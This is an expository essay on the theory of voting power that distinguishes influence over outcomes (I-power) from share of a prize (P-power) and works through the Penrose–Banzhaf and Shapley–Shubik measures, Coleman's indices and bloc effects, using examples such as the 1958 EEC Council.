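# Influence over outcomes and share of the prize as two measures of power

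## Two meanings of power in a vote

The theory of voting power is a small field between political science and mathematics. It tries to quantify how much power a voting rule gives each member of a body, such as a council of states, a parliament of disciplined parties or a meeting of shareholders. The field dates from the 1940s, and for its first fifty years most people in it used "power" to mean both influence over outcomes and share of the prize, without noticing that these were different.

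A committee of five has to decide whether to ban a chemical, and three yes votes are enough. A ban would bind everybody, including members who opposed it and people outside the committee. Power here depends on whose vote could make the difference between a ban and no ban. A second committee of five has a million dollars to hand out, also by three votes. Each proposal is a list of who gets what, and only those who vote for the winning list get any of the money. Hardly any member cares whether a list passes, since one eventually will. They care how much of the million they can expect to receive. Both committees use the same voting rule, so the rule alone doesn't determine which meaning of power is relevant.

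### Rules, quotas and dummies

In this theory, a voting rule determines whether a proposal passes for every possible split of the members into yes and no votes. Three voters can split in eight ways, and *n* voters in 2^*n*. *A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover 2003) puts three conditions on such a rule. A unanimous yes passes the proposal, a unanimous no defeats it, and a proposal that passes must still pass if one of its opponents switches to yes, so extra support can never defeat it. The definition leaves out abstention, which is a real limitation because a permanent member of the UN Security Council can block a resolution by voting no but not by abstaining. Still, nearly all of the literature considers only yes and no votes.

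Game theorists call a rule of this kind a simple game, and they call any set of voters whose yes votes are enough to pass a proposal a winning coalition. The second term can be misleading. The members of a winning coalition need not have agreed on anything; they may just have happened to vote the same way. And voters who defeat a proposal have won in the everyday sense, but defeating it does not make them a winning coalition in the theory.

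Many real voting rules are weighted. Each voter has a number of votes, called the weight, and a proposal passes if the yes votes add up to at least a fixed number, the quota. Voters with very different weights can have equal power. *Voting Power* (Napel, 2017) gives the example of a council whose three members hold 48, 37 and 15 percent of the votes and decide by simple majority. No member has a majority alone, but any two have one together. The member with 15 percent is therefore in the same position as the member with 48 percent, because each needs one ally and either of the other two will do.

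We want to count how often a voter is decisive, meaning that they could reverse the outcome by switching their own vote. A voter who is never decisive, however the others vote, is called a dummy.

The best-known dummy is Luxembourg in the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, which started in 1958 with six member states. When its Council of Ministers decided by qualified majority, France, Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each, and Luxembourg had 1. The quota was 12 out of 17, so Luxembourg could be decisive only if the other yes votes came to exactly 11. This was impossible because the other members all had even numbers of votes. Luxembourg's vote therefore could not alter any result under this rule until the weights changed in 1973.

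A small change in the rule would have given Luxembourg some power. The *Treaty establishing a Single Council and a Single Commission* applied the same weights to some articles of the older coal and steel treaty, but there it required twelve votes "cast by not less than four members". Under that rule Luxembourg is no longer a dummy. If France, Germany and Italy vote yes while Belgium and the Netherlands vote no, the three large states have their twelve votes but need a fourth member, so Luxembourg decides. This happens in only one of the 32 ways in which the other five can vote.

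When three new members joined in 1973, Luxembourg's share of the votes fell from 1 in 17 to 2 in 58 under the nine-member weights in EUR-Lex's *Treaty Establishing the European Economic Community*, but its power rose. The quota was now 41 and the four largest states had 40 votes between them, so Luxembourg's 2 votes could bring them to the quota.

### Influence and share

Felsenthal, Machover and Zwicker (1998), in *The Bicameral Postulates and Indices of a Priori Voting Power*, named the two meanings of power. *I-power* (I for influence) is a voter's potential influence over whether a proposal passes or fails. *P-power* (P for payoff) is a voter's expected share of a fixed prize that the winning side divides among its members. I-power is the relevant measure for the committee on the chemical, and P-power is the relevant measure for the committee with the million dollars.

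I-power and P-power differ in what counts as the outcome of a vote. For I-power, the outcome is whether the proposal passes. Under P-power, what matters is how much each voter ends up with, and passing the proposal is only a step towards that.

I-power is a probability, so it can rise or fall for everybody at once. Suppose three people who each vote by coin toss switch from majority rule to unanimity. Under majority rule, each is decisive when the other two disagree, which happens half the time. Under unanimity, each is decisive only when the other two both vote yes, which happens a quarter of the time, so all three lose I-power. Their P-power stays the same, because it only makes sense as a share of the prize. There is still one prize and the rule still treats all three alike, so each can still expect a third.

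Each meaning has a standard measure. For I-power it is the Penrose–Banzhaf measure, the probability that a voter is decisive when all voters choose yes or no independently and with equal chance. For P-power it is the Shapley–Shubik index. If the voters join the yes side one by one, the index is the fraction of all possible orders in which a given voter turns a losing set into a winning one. It is far from obvious why that fraction should predict a voter's share of a prize. Felsenthal and Machover, who did the most to separate the two notions, doubt that anyone can give P-power a consistent mathematical form at all.

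### Power from the rule alone

Both measures capture a priori power, the power that follows from the voting rule alone. Actual power also depends on preferences, alliances and persuasion.

In 1995, when the European Union had fifteen members, Germany, France, Italy and the United Kingdom each had 10 votes in the Council. Their influence could still differ, because a government gets more of what it wants if it has better diplomats or if its neighbors have no strong feelings about the matter. Equal votes equalized only the part of each country's power that came from the voting rule. Felsenthal and Machover compare this to equality before the law, which does not make people equally successful and isn't meant to.

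To isolate the power that comes from the voting rule, a measure must ignore any information about the particular voters. Measures of I-power therefore treat every split into yes and no as equally likely. Measures of P-power assume that every member wants as large a share as possible and has no bargaining strength beyond what the rule provides.

Many people have objected that a priori measures of voting power ignore what voters want. In 1999 the political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis argued that this makes the measures useless for studying the European Union. Felsenthal and Machover (2000) replied in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, and in their later survey they concede that a priori power does not measure the current power of known voters on known issues. A priori measures of both I-power and P-power are still useful, mainly for writing and judging constitutions,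 because the designer cannot know what members will want in thirty years and should not fit the rule to what they want today. They also provide a baseline for measuring how much alliances and preferences add to or subtract from a voter's power.

Felsenthal and Machover go further and hold that the a priori figure is also the best available estimate of actual power over the long run, because nobody can foresee the issues or who will side with whom. This claim seems less secure, because some alliances last for decades. Someone who cannot predict next year's votes may still know which two countries usually vote together.

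Max Albert, another critic, objected to the step from "we know nothing" to "all splits are equally likely". The reply is that this step causes contradictions when there are infinitely many possibilities, but a council has a finite number of clearly distinct ones. That is correct, but it shows only that the calculation is consistent. It leaves open how closely any real council's votes resemble coin tosses.

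A priori measures of power cannot answer every question. *Negative Representation and Instability in Democratic Elections* (2018), which also uses the case of Luxembourg, points out that when every citizen has one vote, every such measure gives every citizen the same power. Finding out whose opinions an election represents better therefore requires taking those opinions into account.

The distinction between a priori and actual power is separate from the one between influence and share, so a voter's influence can be measured either a priori or as it actually is. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) addresses actual influence with a measure that can take account of what the other people want and how they behave strategically.

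### How the two meanings ran together

Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the convention that drafted the US Constitution in 1787, saw that a state's power need not be proportional to its votes. Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist who had studied mathematics, gave the first scientific treatment in 1946. He asked how a world assembly, such as people then hoped the United Nations would become, should distribute its votes. He measured a voter's power by how far the chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half, and noted that this excess is half the chance of being decisive. His measure involves neither a prize nor bargaining. According to *Voting Power Measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004), the mainstream literature hardly mentioned him until the late 1990s.

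Researchers dated the study of voting power from 1954, when Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*. They used cooperative game theory, which studies players who can make binding agreements and divide what they win. The year before, Shapley had worked out a value for each player in such a game, which game theorists came to interpret as what the player can expect to get from it. The 1954 paper applied that value to committees. Most readers took this for the first measure of voting power, so they also took voting power to be a matter of winnings, though they often still described it as influence. For example, *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* (1964), by the political scientist William Riker, introduces the Shapley–Shubik index as a voter's power "to determine an outcome", but then explains it as the chance of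 being the last member to join a minimal winning coalition, which is an attractive position.

The US Supreme Court had ruled that one person's vote should be worth as nearly as possible the same as another's, and one possible way to comply was to give more votes to legislators from larger districts. In 1965, the American lawyer John Banzhaf set out to show what was wrong with this approach by counting the combinations of votes in which a given legislator could change the result. Penrose had already proposed the same idea, but Banzhaf didn't know that. He rejected the Shapley–Shubik index because it treated legislators as players seeking winnings. In later papers, though, he wrote that the two measures were substantially in accord.

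The worst of the confusion came from dividing each voter's figure by the total so that the figures add up to 1. Banzhaf cared about the ratio of one legislator's power to another's, and this step is convenient for comparing ratios. His followers took it, and the result is the Banzhaf index. Because the Shapley–Shubik index is also a set of fractions that add up to 1, people read the two the same way, as shares of a fixed total. But the total used to calculate the Banzhaf index changes when the voting rule changes.

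Felsenthal and Machover describe a committee of four in which three members have one vote each, the fourth has none, and the quota is three. Each voting member is decisive a quarter of the time and has a Banzhaf index of one third. If the fourth member is given a vote and the quota stays at three, each of the original three becomes decisive three times in eight, because their vote now decides the outcome whenever exactly two of the other three vote yes. But the index of each falls to a quarter, because four people now share the total, so anyone who looks only at the index will wrongly conclude that the three have lost power.

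Even experts confused the two ideas. The sociologist James Coleman had objected in 1971 that most votes have no spoils to divide, but few took notice. In 1980 the political philosopher Brian Barry dismissed the Banzhaf index as "a mere gimmick", assuming that it shared out a fixed total, and then proposed a measure of his own that was exactly half the Penrose–Banzhaf measure. Felsenthal and Machover made the same kind of mistake in 1995, and Machover, in *Notions of A Priori Voting Power*, counts the two of them "among the sinners". They corrected it in work with Zwicker, which introduced the names I-power and P-power. The history above comes largely from them, and they take a side in the debate, but the passages they quote from Banzhaf and Barry do show both writers confusing the two ideas.

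Both I-power and P-power belong to voters. I-power requires a vote that could change the result, and P-power requires a place on the winning side. In a footnote, Felsenthal and Machover imagine an outsider with neither, who will gain a million pounds if a council passes a certain bill and lose a million if it doesn't. They ask how much this person should pay to control one member's vote. The amount depends on how often that member is decisive, so the outsider should have paid nothing for Luxembourg's vote in 1958, which was never decisive.

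An outsider can benefit from a committee's decision without buying any votes. A company that makes the substitute for a banned chemical may gain more from the ban than anyone on the committee. If a member of the second committee has signed over his winnings to a creditor, the creditor will collect that member's whole share of the million. By the definitions, neither has any power of either kind. It is unclear whether that is the right conclusion about someone who ends up with the prize without casting a vote.

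## Choosing which meaning a decision calls for

Real bodies are harder to classify than the committee that votes on a chemical or the committee that hands out a million dollars, because each of those does only one thing. Felsenthal and Machover set out the assumptions behind I-power and P-power, and each assumption suggests a question to ask about a decision. The first question is whether there is a prize to divide, because without one there is no P-power to measure.

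### Is there a prize to divide?

If the UN Security Council imposes an arms embargo, every state has to observe it, including those that voted against it and those with no seat on the Council. The relevant meaning of power is I-power, because the outcome affects everyone however they voted. P-power is the relevant meaning when five business partners decide by majority how to divide the profit from a sale, because any three of them can leave the other two with nothing.

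A decision offers a prize only if the winners can keep the money from the losers and choose how to split it among themselves. A parliament that raises the state pension may spend billions, but the money is not a prize, because pensioners receive the increase whichever party they support. Experts disagree even about well-known bodies such as the Security Council. Shapley used it as an example of a body where acquiring power is itself the payoff. Felsenthal and Machover object that a Council decision is a public good, or a public bad, which can help or harm all the members and many outsiders.

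Coleman criticized the Shapley–Shubik index on the same grounds in 1971. He noted that value and power are the same thing in the games for which Shapley devised his value, because what a player can expect to get is what he can make happen. Shapley and Shubik applied this to committees by setting the value of the whole game at 1 and awarding it to any coalition large enough to pass a proposal. Coleman objected that most committees have no such prize to award. A collective action ordinarily "carries its own consequences", which the winners cannot reassign among themselves, and the usual problem is whether the committee will act at all.

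An earlier version of Coleman's paper, *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (Coleman 1968), mentions water pollution as a nuisance that groups find hard to restrain. This example illustrates his point well, because nobody could reserve a clean river for the people who voted to clean it. Coleman therefore proposed measures of a member's power to block an action and power to initiate one, both forms of I-power.

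He allowed for unusual cases, such as a party convention that nominates a candidate. The winning candidate gives spoils to the delegations that supported him, so a delegation may care more about backing the winner early than about who wins.

The exception may be wider than Coleman suggested. *Bargaining in legislatures over government formation* points out that in parliamentary democracies, legislators' most important decisions are choosing a new government and deciding whether to keep the current one. Parties that form a coalition government share out the ministries, and parties outside it get none. But a government also makes policy for the whole country, as a party's nominee may go on to do. Coleman was right that decisions nearly always have consequences for everybody, but that doesn't mean they rarely involve spoils.

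### What do voters want, and can they make deals?

I-power assumes that voters care about policy. A member of a hospital ethics board who votes on a drug trial supports it if she thinks it should go ahead. Neither the quota nor her colleagues' plans affect her choice, unless voting has a downside for her and she can see that the trial will be rejected anyway. P-power assumes that voters want to be on the winning side and to get as much of the prize as they can. An example is a small party that will join whichever large party offers it better ministries. Its vote depends on the voting rule, because the rule determines how much the other parties need it.

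Some people enjoy being on the winning side for its own sake. This enjoyment does not create P-power, because it is not a fixed sum that they can divide.

P-power also requires the members of a coalition to agree before the vote on who will get what, and to be able to check that each of them voted as promised. Felsenthal and Machover conclude that P-power makes no sense where voting is secret. I-power makes sense whether voting is secret or open, since each voter votes on the merits. A club that elects its president by secret ballot gives its members only I-power, whereas a council that awards contracts by open roll call could also give its members P-power.

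The conclusion about secret voting is a little too strong. If a secret vote is unanimous, everyone knows how everyone voted. Members can also write the shares into the proposal, which gives those who stand to gain a reason to vote for it even if nobody can check their votes. Secrecy does rule out the prize as Felsenthal and Machover define it, which goes only to those who voted yes.

Open voting and reliable deals are not enough to establish P-power. Two governments may trade votes, one supporting the other's fishing policy in return for support on farming, but both policies will still bind everybody. P-power also does not cover every reward for voting. Only the yes side can win the prize, so the standard definition does not apply if a lobby pays members to defeat a bill.

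### Is a share enough?

Shares are enough to compare two members under the same rule. Felsenthal and Machover found that Greece had twice as much I-power as Ireland in the Council of the European Community in 1981, and the ratio is the same in the Penrose–Banzhaf measure and the Banzhaf index. Comparing two rules requires knowing how much influence each member has, because a member's share can rise while its influence falls. When Spain and Portugal joined in 1986, Ireland's Banzhaf index rose even though its vote became decisive less often.

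The three voters who switch between majority rule and unanimity are a simpler example of this. Three people can join the yes side in six orders. The last to join turns a losing set into a winning one under unanimity, and the second does so under majority rule. Each person comes last in two orders and second in two, so each has a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/3 under both rules, and only their Penrose–Banzhaf measure changes. Machover gives the figures for seven voters, where the gap between the two rules is far larger.

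| Voters and rule | Shapley–Shubik index of each | Penrose–Banzhaf measure of each |
|---|---|---|
| Three, unanimity | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Three, majority | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Seven, unanimity | 1/7 | 1/64 |
| Seven, majority | 1/7 | 5/16 |

If the seven are dividing a prize, the constant 1/7 is correct. If they are deciding whether to ban a chemical, it is misleading, because each of them is twenty times as likely to be decisive under majority rule as under unanimity. Even so, Machover notes that a voter who expects the others to oppose her will prefer unanimity, because it lets her stop them. He calls this the "Thatcher-in-Europe syndrome", after the British prime minister.

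Confusing amounts with shares can make sensible behavior look foolish. In their attack on power measures, Garrett and Tsebelis considered four Mediterranean governments in the fifteen-member Council of the European Union. The governments' separate Banzhaf indices added up to about 0.32, but if they always voted as a bloc, the bloc's index would be only 0.247. Garrett and Tsebelis asked why the four would ever form one. That would be a good question if these figures were shares of a prize, but they come from a measure of influence. Felsenthal and Machover point out that the bloc's probability of being decisive would be 0.355, while the four separate probabilities add up to only 0.325. Even that sum is not the four governments' joint influence, since more than one of them can be decisive in the same vote.

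In *I-Power and P-Power*, Turnovec, Mercik and Mazurkiewicz argue that there is no real difference between a member's absolute and relative power. They reason that a committee's power comes from its authority to decide, and that keeping things as they are is as much a decision as changing them, so a higher quota does not make the committee less powerful. This is a fair point about the committee, but it does not carry over to its members. When three people decide by unanimity, each one's vote makes no difference three times out of four, however much authority the three have together.

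Turnovec and colleagues use an example to show that shares of influence can mislead. Five members have 6, 4, 1, 1 and 1 votes, and the quota is 9. If the largest member permanently gives up one vote, it becomes decisive in 8 of the 16 possible splits of the others, down from 9. Yet its Banzhaf index rises from 9/19 to 1/2, because the three smallest members become dummies and drop out of the total. Its Shapley–Shubik index falls, as one would expect, from 0.55 to 0.5. Turnovec and colleagues advise against using the Banzhaf index without the Penrose–Banzhaf measure beside it, which seems right.

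### Decisions that set policy and hand out money

Suppose a regional council of five needs three votes to pass its budget. The budget sets a tax rate for the whole region and includes ten million dollars in grants, which the three members who vote for it keep for their own districts. I-power is the right measure for the tax rate, and since each member has one vote, each is decisive with probability 3/8. For the grants, the right measure is P-power, and each member can expect a fifth of the money, or two million dollars. Averaging the two figures would make no sense, because one is a probability and the other is a share of money.

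If the grants followed a fixed formula, such as a set amount per resident, there would be no prize. A district would receive its money whether or not its member supported the budget. The grants would be one more consequence of passing the budget, so I-power would be the right measure for the whole bill.

When a bill combines a tax with grants, a member may accept a tax rate she dislikes to get a road for her district, and then her vote no longer reflects her opinion of the tax. The figure of 3/8 still correctly describes the voting rule, but it becomes a poor guide to whose opinion on taxes will prevail. Separate votes on the tax and the grants would reduce the problem, though members could still trade one vote for the other. If the council has to vote on everything at once, one can only report both figures and say which part of the bill the members seem to care about more.

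Some researchers have tried to combine the two meanings in a single index. In 1978 R. J. Johnston started from Banzhaf's count of how often a member could make a winning coalition lose by leaving. When several members of a coalition could each do this, he divided one point equally among them, as if it were a payment. Manfred Holler's 1982 "public good index" considers only minimal winning coalitions, which would lose if any member left, and credits every member with the full benefit because a public good does not have to be divided.

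Machover's objection to Holler's index is convincing. If one person's enjoyment of a good takes nothing away from the others, the group has nothing to bargain over and no reason to exclude anybody, so it is hard to see why only the smallest coalitions should count. He and Felsenthal reject both indices because they find no coherent justification for either. Someone facing a mixed decision is better off with two separate answers.

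### Fixed proposals and bargaining

Decisions also differ in what the committee can do with a proposal. Laruelle and Valenciano (2005), in *Voting power: notes for a revision of the paradigm*, distinguish two kinds of committee. A take-it-or-leave-it committee receives separate proposals from outside and can only accept or reject them. A bargaining committee can change a proposal to seek an agreement that all its members will accept. Voters in a referendum resemble a take-it-or-leave-it committee because they cannot amend the question, while governments negotiating the text of a treaty resemble a bargaining committee.

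In a take-it-or-leave-it committee, members can do no better than vote for what they prefer, which is how I-power assumes they behave. But Laruelle and Valenciano think these members care mainly about success, meaning that the result goes the way they voted. They also think researchers have paid too much attention to being decisive. Luxembourg was never decisive in 1958, but if votes were coin tosses, it would have been successful half the time by luck. Penrose's link between success and decisiveness means that both rank voters in the same order, but Napel notes that the link holds only when all splits are equally likely. If voters tend to agree, someone who shares the majority's tastes can be successful nearly always while having little influence.

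Bargaining committees do not fit neatly under I-power or P-power. Their members may bargain over a sum of money, but they may equally bargain over fishing limits that will bind all of them. Laruelle and Valenciano cover both cases by extending the bargaining theory of the mathematician John Nash. In their model, the members settle on the agreement that makes this product as large as possible:

$$\prod_i (x_i - d_i)^{w_i}$$

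Here *x*ᵢ is the value of the agreement to member *i*, *d*ᵢ is what the member gets if the talks fail, and *w*ᵢ is the member's bargaining power, which depends on the voting rule. A larger *w*ᵢ moves the agreement closer to what that member wants. For example, if three members with bargaining powers of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 are dividing a million dollars, value every dollar equally and get nothing without an agreement, the product is largest when they receive $500,000, $250,000 and $250,000. Each member's share of the money equals their bargaining power, so P-power is a special case of this model. If the same three negotiate fishing limits, their bargaining powers still affect the result but don't represent shares of a prize.

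Bargaining power depends on both the voting rule and the bargaining procedure, including who gets to make the next offer. Laruelle and Valenciano (2008), in *Noncooperative foundations of bargaining power in committees and the Shapley-Shubik index*, modeled various bargaining procedures and showed that the Shapley–Shubik index and other indices can all emerge as limiting cases.

How power should be divided in a council of countries with different populations depends on whether the council votes on fixed proposals or bargains. If it votes on fixed proposals, and votes are modeled as coin tosses, citizens have equal indirect influence when each country's Penrose–Banzhaf measure is proportional to the square root of its population. A country with four times as many people should then have twice the power. For a council that bargains, Laruelle and Valenciano recommend bargaining power proportional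 to population, at least under idealized conditions, so the larger country should have four times as much.

The same committee often both bargains over a proposal and votes on a fixed one. A council may negotiate a text for months and then vote on a final version that nobody can change. What each member can do in the final vote is a source of leverage during the talks, even though the vote may look like a formality by the time it is held.

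### Does each index belong to one meaning?

Turnovec and colleagues reject pairing I-power with the Penrose–Banzhaf measure and P-power with the Shapley–Shubik index. They derive the Shapley–Shubik index without any prize or bargaining, by ranking members according to how strongly they support a proposal. If one member votes yes, so does everyone who supports the proposal more strongly. Each ranking has one member, the pivot, whose vote always matches the result. If all rankings are equally likely, a member's chance of being the pivot equals that member's Shapley–Shubik index.

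The game theorist Guillermo Owen noticed that the Banzhaf index can also serve as a value for players in a cooperative game, so one could use it to divide a prize. Turnovec and colleagues conclude that if either index expresses P-power, so does the other, and that both can also be interpreted as I-power. *Negative Representation and Instability in Democratic Elections* supports the I-power interpretation, since it treats both indices as the probability of casting the deciding vote and finds that they differ only in the method of randomly splitting the voters.

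Many researchers also use the Shapley–Shubik index where nobody is dividing a prize. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026) describes it as a key tool for analyzing who controls a company. But this usage is weak evidence that the index suits such cases, because researchers confused the two meanings for so long. Felsenthal and Machover cite a study by the economist Dennis Leech of companies with a few very large shareholders and many small ones. In that study, the Banzhaf index matched expert judgments of the large shareholders' power much better than the Shapley–Shubik index did.

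Philip Straffin's 1977 derivation is harder to dismiss. He supposed that each proposal has a level of appeal, *p*, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and that every voter says yes with probability *p*. It is as if the voters toss separate coins with the same bias, which changes from one proposal to the next. Leech confirms in *Power Indices And Probabilistic Voting Assumptions* that the Shapley–Shubik index needs a common distribution of this kind, a stronger condition than the Banzhaf index needs.

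With three voters and unanimity, a voter is decisive when both of the others say yes, which has probability *p*². Under majority rule she is decisive when they disagree, which has probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). Averaging over all values of *p* gives

$$\int_0^1 p^2\,dp = \frac{1}{3}, \qquad \int_0^1 2p(1-p)\,dp = \frac{1}{3}.$$

These are the Shapley–Shubik values, but here they are probabilities of changing the result. Because the other two voters share a bias, they agree more often than independent voters would. This makes the third voter decisive more often under unanimity and less often under majority rule. With independent voters, her influence differed between the two rules despite the equal values, but on Straffin's assumption she is decisive equally often under both.

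Felsenthal and Machover accept that Straffin's version of the index measures I-power, but argue that it doesn't measure a priori power because it assumes that voters behave like identical clones. "Clones" is an exaggeration, since any two of Straffin's voters agree two thirds of the time, compared with half the time for independent coin tosses. Straffin does assume something about how voters are related, but so does anyone who assumes they are independent. Someone who knows nothing about a council doesn't know whether its proposals tend to be popular, and Straffin's *p* is a reasonable way to represent that ignorance. *Power Indices and minimal winning Coalitions* (2008) recommends the Penrose–Banzhaf index when voters decide independently and the Shapley–Shubik index when a common belief influences them all.

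*On subgame consistency of the Shapley-Shubik power index* (Haimanko, 2025) is a more recent attempt to connect the Shapley–Shubik index with influence. Haimanko accepts the distinction between I-power and P-power, and agrees that it may be impossible to measure P-power when the winners receive nothing tangible or the benefit is a public good. Most earlier derivations of the index assumed that the voters' figures add up to 1, which is natural for shares but not for influence. Haimanko replaces this assumption with a condition for rules under which nobody has a veto. A voter's power under the original rule should equal the average of that voter's power when each voter is made inactive in turn.

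Under majority rule with three voters, an inactive voter has no power. If either of the others is inactive, the remaining two must both say yes, and each has a power of 1/2 by either measure. The average of 0, 1/2 and 1/2 is 1/3, which matches the Shapley–Shubik index but not the Penrose–Banzhaf measure of 1/2. Haimanko proves that only the Shapley–Shubik index satisfies even a weak form of this condition together with two standard ones. It is less clear whether influence ought to satisfy it. When a voter drops out and the quota stays the same, proposals become harder to pass, so the average voter could plausibly lose influence.

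The two meanings still differ. One third can be a voter's chance of changing the result or the share of a prize that she expects, and these would be different facts about her even if the same formula produced both numbers. Before Turnovec and colleagues wrote, Machover had argued that a measure must start from an ordinary idea of power, and that a model or a set of axioms can connect this idea to a formula but cannot replace it. Turnovec and colleagues themselves credit the distinction between the two meanings with raising the question of what voting power is.

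One therefore has to choose a meaning of power before choosing an index. For I-power, the choice of index then depends on whether to treat the votes as independent or as subject to a common influence. For P-power, the Shapley–Shubik index is the best-known candidate, but Machover knows of no convincing model of how more than two voters would bargain, so the case for using it to predict their shares depends on how plausible one finds Shapley's axioms.

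## Calculating influence over the outcome

If the votes count as independent, anyone can work out a member's influence in a small body by hand. List every way in which the other members can split into yes and no, count the splits in which the member's own vote would settle the matter, and divide by the number of splits. With *n* voters the others can split in 2^(*n*−1) ways, so the Penrose–Banzhaf measure of voter *i* is

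$$\psi_i=\frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}}\sum_{S}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *S* runs over all sets of other voters who might say yes, and *v* is 1 if a set has enough votes to pass a proposal and 0 if it doesn't. The bracket therefore equals 1 when voter *i* is decisive and 0 otherwise.

In the six-member Council of 1958, a proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes to pass. France had 4 votes, so it was decisive when the other members cast between 8 and 11 yes votes. If Germany and Italy both voted yes, they supplied 8, and France was decisive in six of the eight ways Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg could vote, because those added no more than 3. If only one of the two voted yes, France was decisive only if Belgium and the Netherlands both did too, however Luxembourg voted, which gives four more cases. If neither voted yes, the others had at most 5 votes, so France's 4 could not bring the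 total to 12. France was therefore decisive in 10 of the 32 ways the other five members could vote, or 5/16.

Belgium, with 2 votes, was decisive when the other states' yes votes totalled 10 or 11. This requires yes votes from two of the three large states and the Netherlands, with Luxembourg again voting either way, which gives 6 splits.

| Member | Votes | Yes votes needed from the others | Decisive, out of 32 | Penrose–Banzhaf measure | On the successful side, out of 64 |
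|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Italy (each) | 4 | 8 to 11 | 10 | 5/16 | 42 |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 2 | 10 or 11 | 6 | 3/16 | 38 |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 32 |

Listing every split is slow in larger bodies. In a council of 27, the other 26 members can split in about 67 million ways. Napel describes a faster method, which multiplies together a factor (1 + *x*^*w*) for each of the other members, where *w* is that member's number of votes. The coefficient of *x*^*k* in the product is the number of splits with exactly *k* yes votes. For France's five colleagues the product is (1 + *x*⁴)²(1 + *x*²)²(1 + *x*), which includes the terms 3*x*⁸ + 3*x*⁹ + 2*x*¹⁰ + 2*x*¹¹, and their coefficients add up to the same 10. When this method also takes too long, researchers count within a random sample of splits.

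### Success without influence

The last column of the table counts something else, namely how often the result goes the way the member voted. Penrose began from this number. In 1952 he doubled his earlier measure, which gave it the form that researchers use now:

$$\psi_i = 2r_i - 1$$

where *r*ᵢ is the probability that voter *i* is on the successful side. For France, 2 × 42/64 − 1 = 5/16.

We can see why this works by pairing the 64 splits so that the two in each pair differ only in France's vote. In 10 of the 32 pairs France is decisive, so the result follows its vote and France succeeds both times. In the other 22 pairs the result is the same however France votes, so it succeeds once and fails once. France therefore succeeds in 20 + 22 = 42 splits. Luxembourg is never decisive, so it succeeds once in each of its 32 pairs, and all 32 successes are luck. Doubling the success rate and subtracting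 1 takes away what chance alone would give, so that a dummy scores 0 and a dictator scores 1.

The formula can greatly overstate influence when applied to real voting records. In an example from Gelman's *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2003), 90 percent of a committee votes yes. The formula gives a typical member an influence of 0.8, though no single vote could have changed the result.

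### Stopping a proposal and getting one through

A voter can be decisive by saving a proposal or by sinking it, and the Penrose–Banzhaf measure lumps the two together. Coleman's measures separate them. Let *d* be the number of splits of the others in which the voter is decisive, and let *W* be the number of winning coalitions among all 2^*n* splits. Then

$$\text{power to prevent}=\frac{d}{W},\qquad \text{power to initiate}=\frac{d}{2^{n}-W}$$

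The power to prevent is the probability that the voter is decisive, given that the proposal passes. The power to initiate is the same probability given that it fails. Coleman also measured the body's power to act, *W*/2^*n*, the probability that a proposal passes.

A vote among three people shows the difference. Under unanimity, a proposal passes in only one of the eight possible combinations of yes and no votes, so each person's power to prevent is 1 and power to initiate is 1/7. Under majority rule, it passes in four of the eight, and both powers are 1/2. Moving from majority rule to unanimity doubles each person's power to prevent and cuts their power to initiate by more than two thirds.

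In the Council of 1958, 14 of the 64 possible splits of the vote passed a proposal. France's power to prevent was 10/14, or 0.71, and its power to initiate was 10/50, or 0.20. Belgium's figures were 0.43 and 0.12. Felsenthal and Machover show that the Penrose–Banzhaf measure is the harmonic mean of the two powers (the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals). For France the reciprocals are 1.4 and 5, which average 3.2, so its Penrose–Banzhaf measure is 1/3.2, or 5/16.

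Coleman found that the UN Security Council's original rules left it almost unable to act, and that its later enlargement reduced its power to act still further. Counting the possible combinations of votes, with abstention treated as a no, gives the same result. The original Council needed yes votes from all five permanent members and at least two of the other six, which happens in 57 of 2,048 combinations, or 2.8 percent. The enlarged Council of fifteen needs the five and at least four of the other ten, which happens in 2.6 percent.

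Separating the two powers matters most for members with a veto. Leech (2002), in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices*, applied Coleman's measures to the choice of voting rules for the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the EU Council. Some IMF decisions need 85 percent of the votes, and the United States had 17.5 percent, so it could block any of them and its power to prevent was 1. But its Banzhaf index was 6.5 percent, according to Leech's figures as cited in *How Banzhaf Makes a Victor* (de Raaij, Duchin and colleagues, 2026). Rescaling Coleman's measures so that the members' values add up to 1 would also hide the veto. Both measures divide *d* by a number that is the same for every member, so rescaling either one produces the Banzhaf index.

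### Sums and shares

If France, Germany and Belgium had bound themselves to vote together in 1958, they would have formed a bloc with 10 votes that needed 2 more from Italy (4), the Netherlands (2) and Luxembourg (1). Those three could vote in eight ways, and the bloc would be decisive in six of them, so its influence would be 0.75. Adding the three members' separate measures gives 13/16, or 0.8125, which overstates their joint influence.

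The sum can also be too low. The separate influences of France, Germany and Italy add up to 15/16, but as a bloc they would have had 12 votes, enough to pass or defeat anything by themselves, and so an influence of 1. Felsenthal and Machover point out that the separate figures assume that members act independently, but a pact ends that independence and in effect creates a new voting rule.

Blocs also change the total amount of influence. Gelman calculated the chance of being decisive for nine people with one vote each, where every bloc holds an internal majority vote and then casts all its votes for the winner.

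| Arrangement of the nine | Each bloc member | Each outsider | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blocs | – | 0.273 | 0.273 |
| One bloc of five | 0.375 | 0 | 0.208 |
| One bloc of three | 0.391 | 0.156 | 0.234 |
| Three blocs of three | 0.250 | – | 0.250 |

When three of the nine people form a bloc, they gain influence at the expense of the other six. Those six can then raise their influence from 0.156 to 0.250 by forming two blocs of three, but all nine then have less influence than at the start. Gelman treats this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best move leaves everybody worse off.

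The other common error is comparing rescaled values across rules. This error made three members of a committee of four seem to lose power when the fourth gained a vote. Their shares fell because the committee's total doubled, from 3/4 to 3/2, while each of the three members' measures rose by only half.

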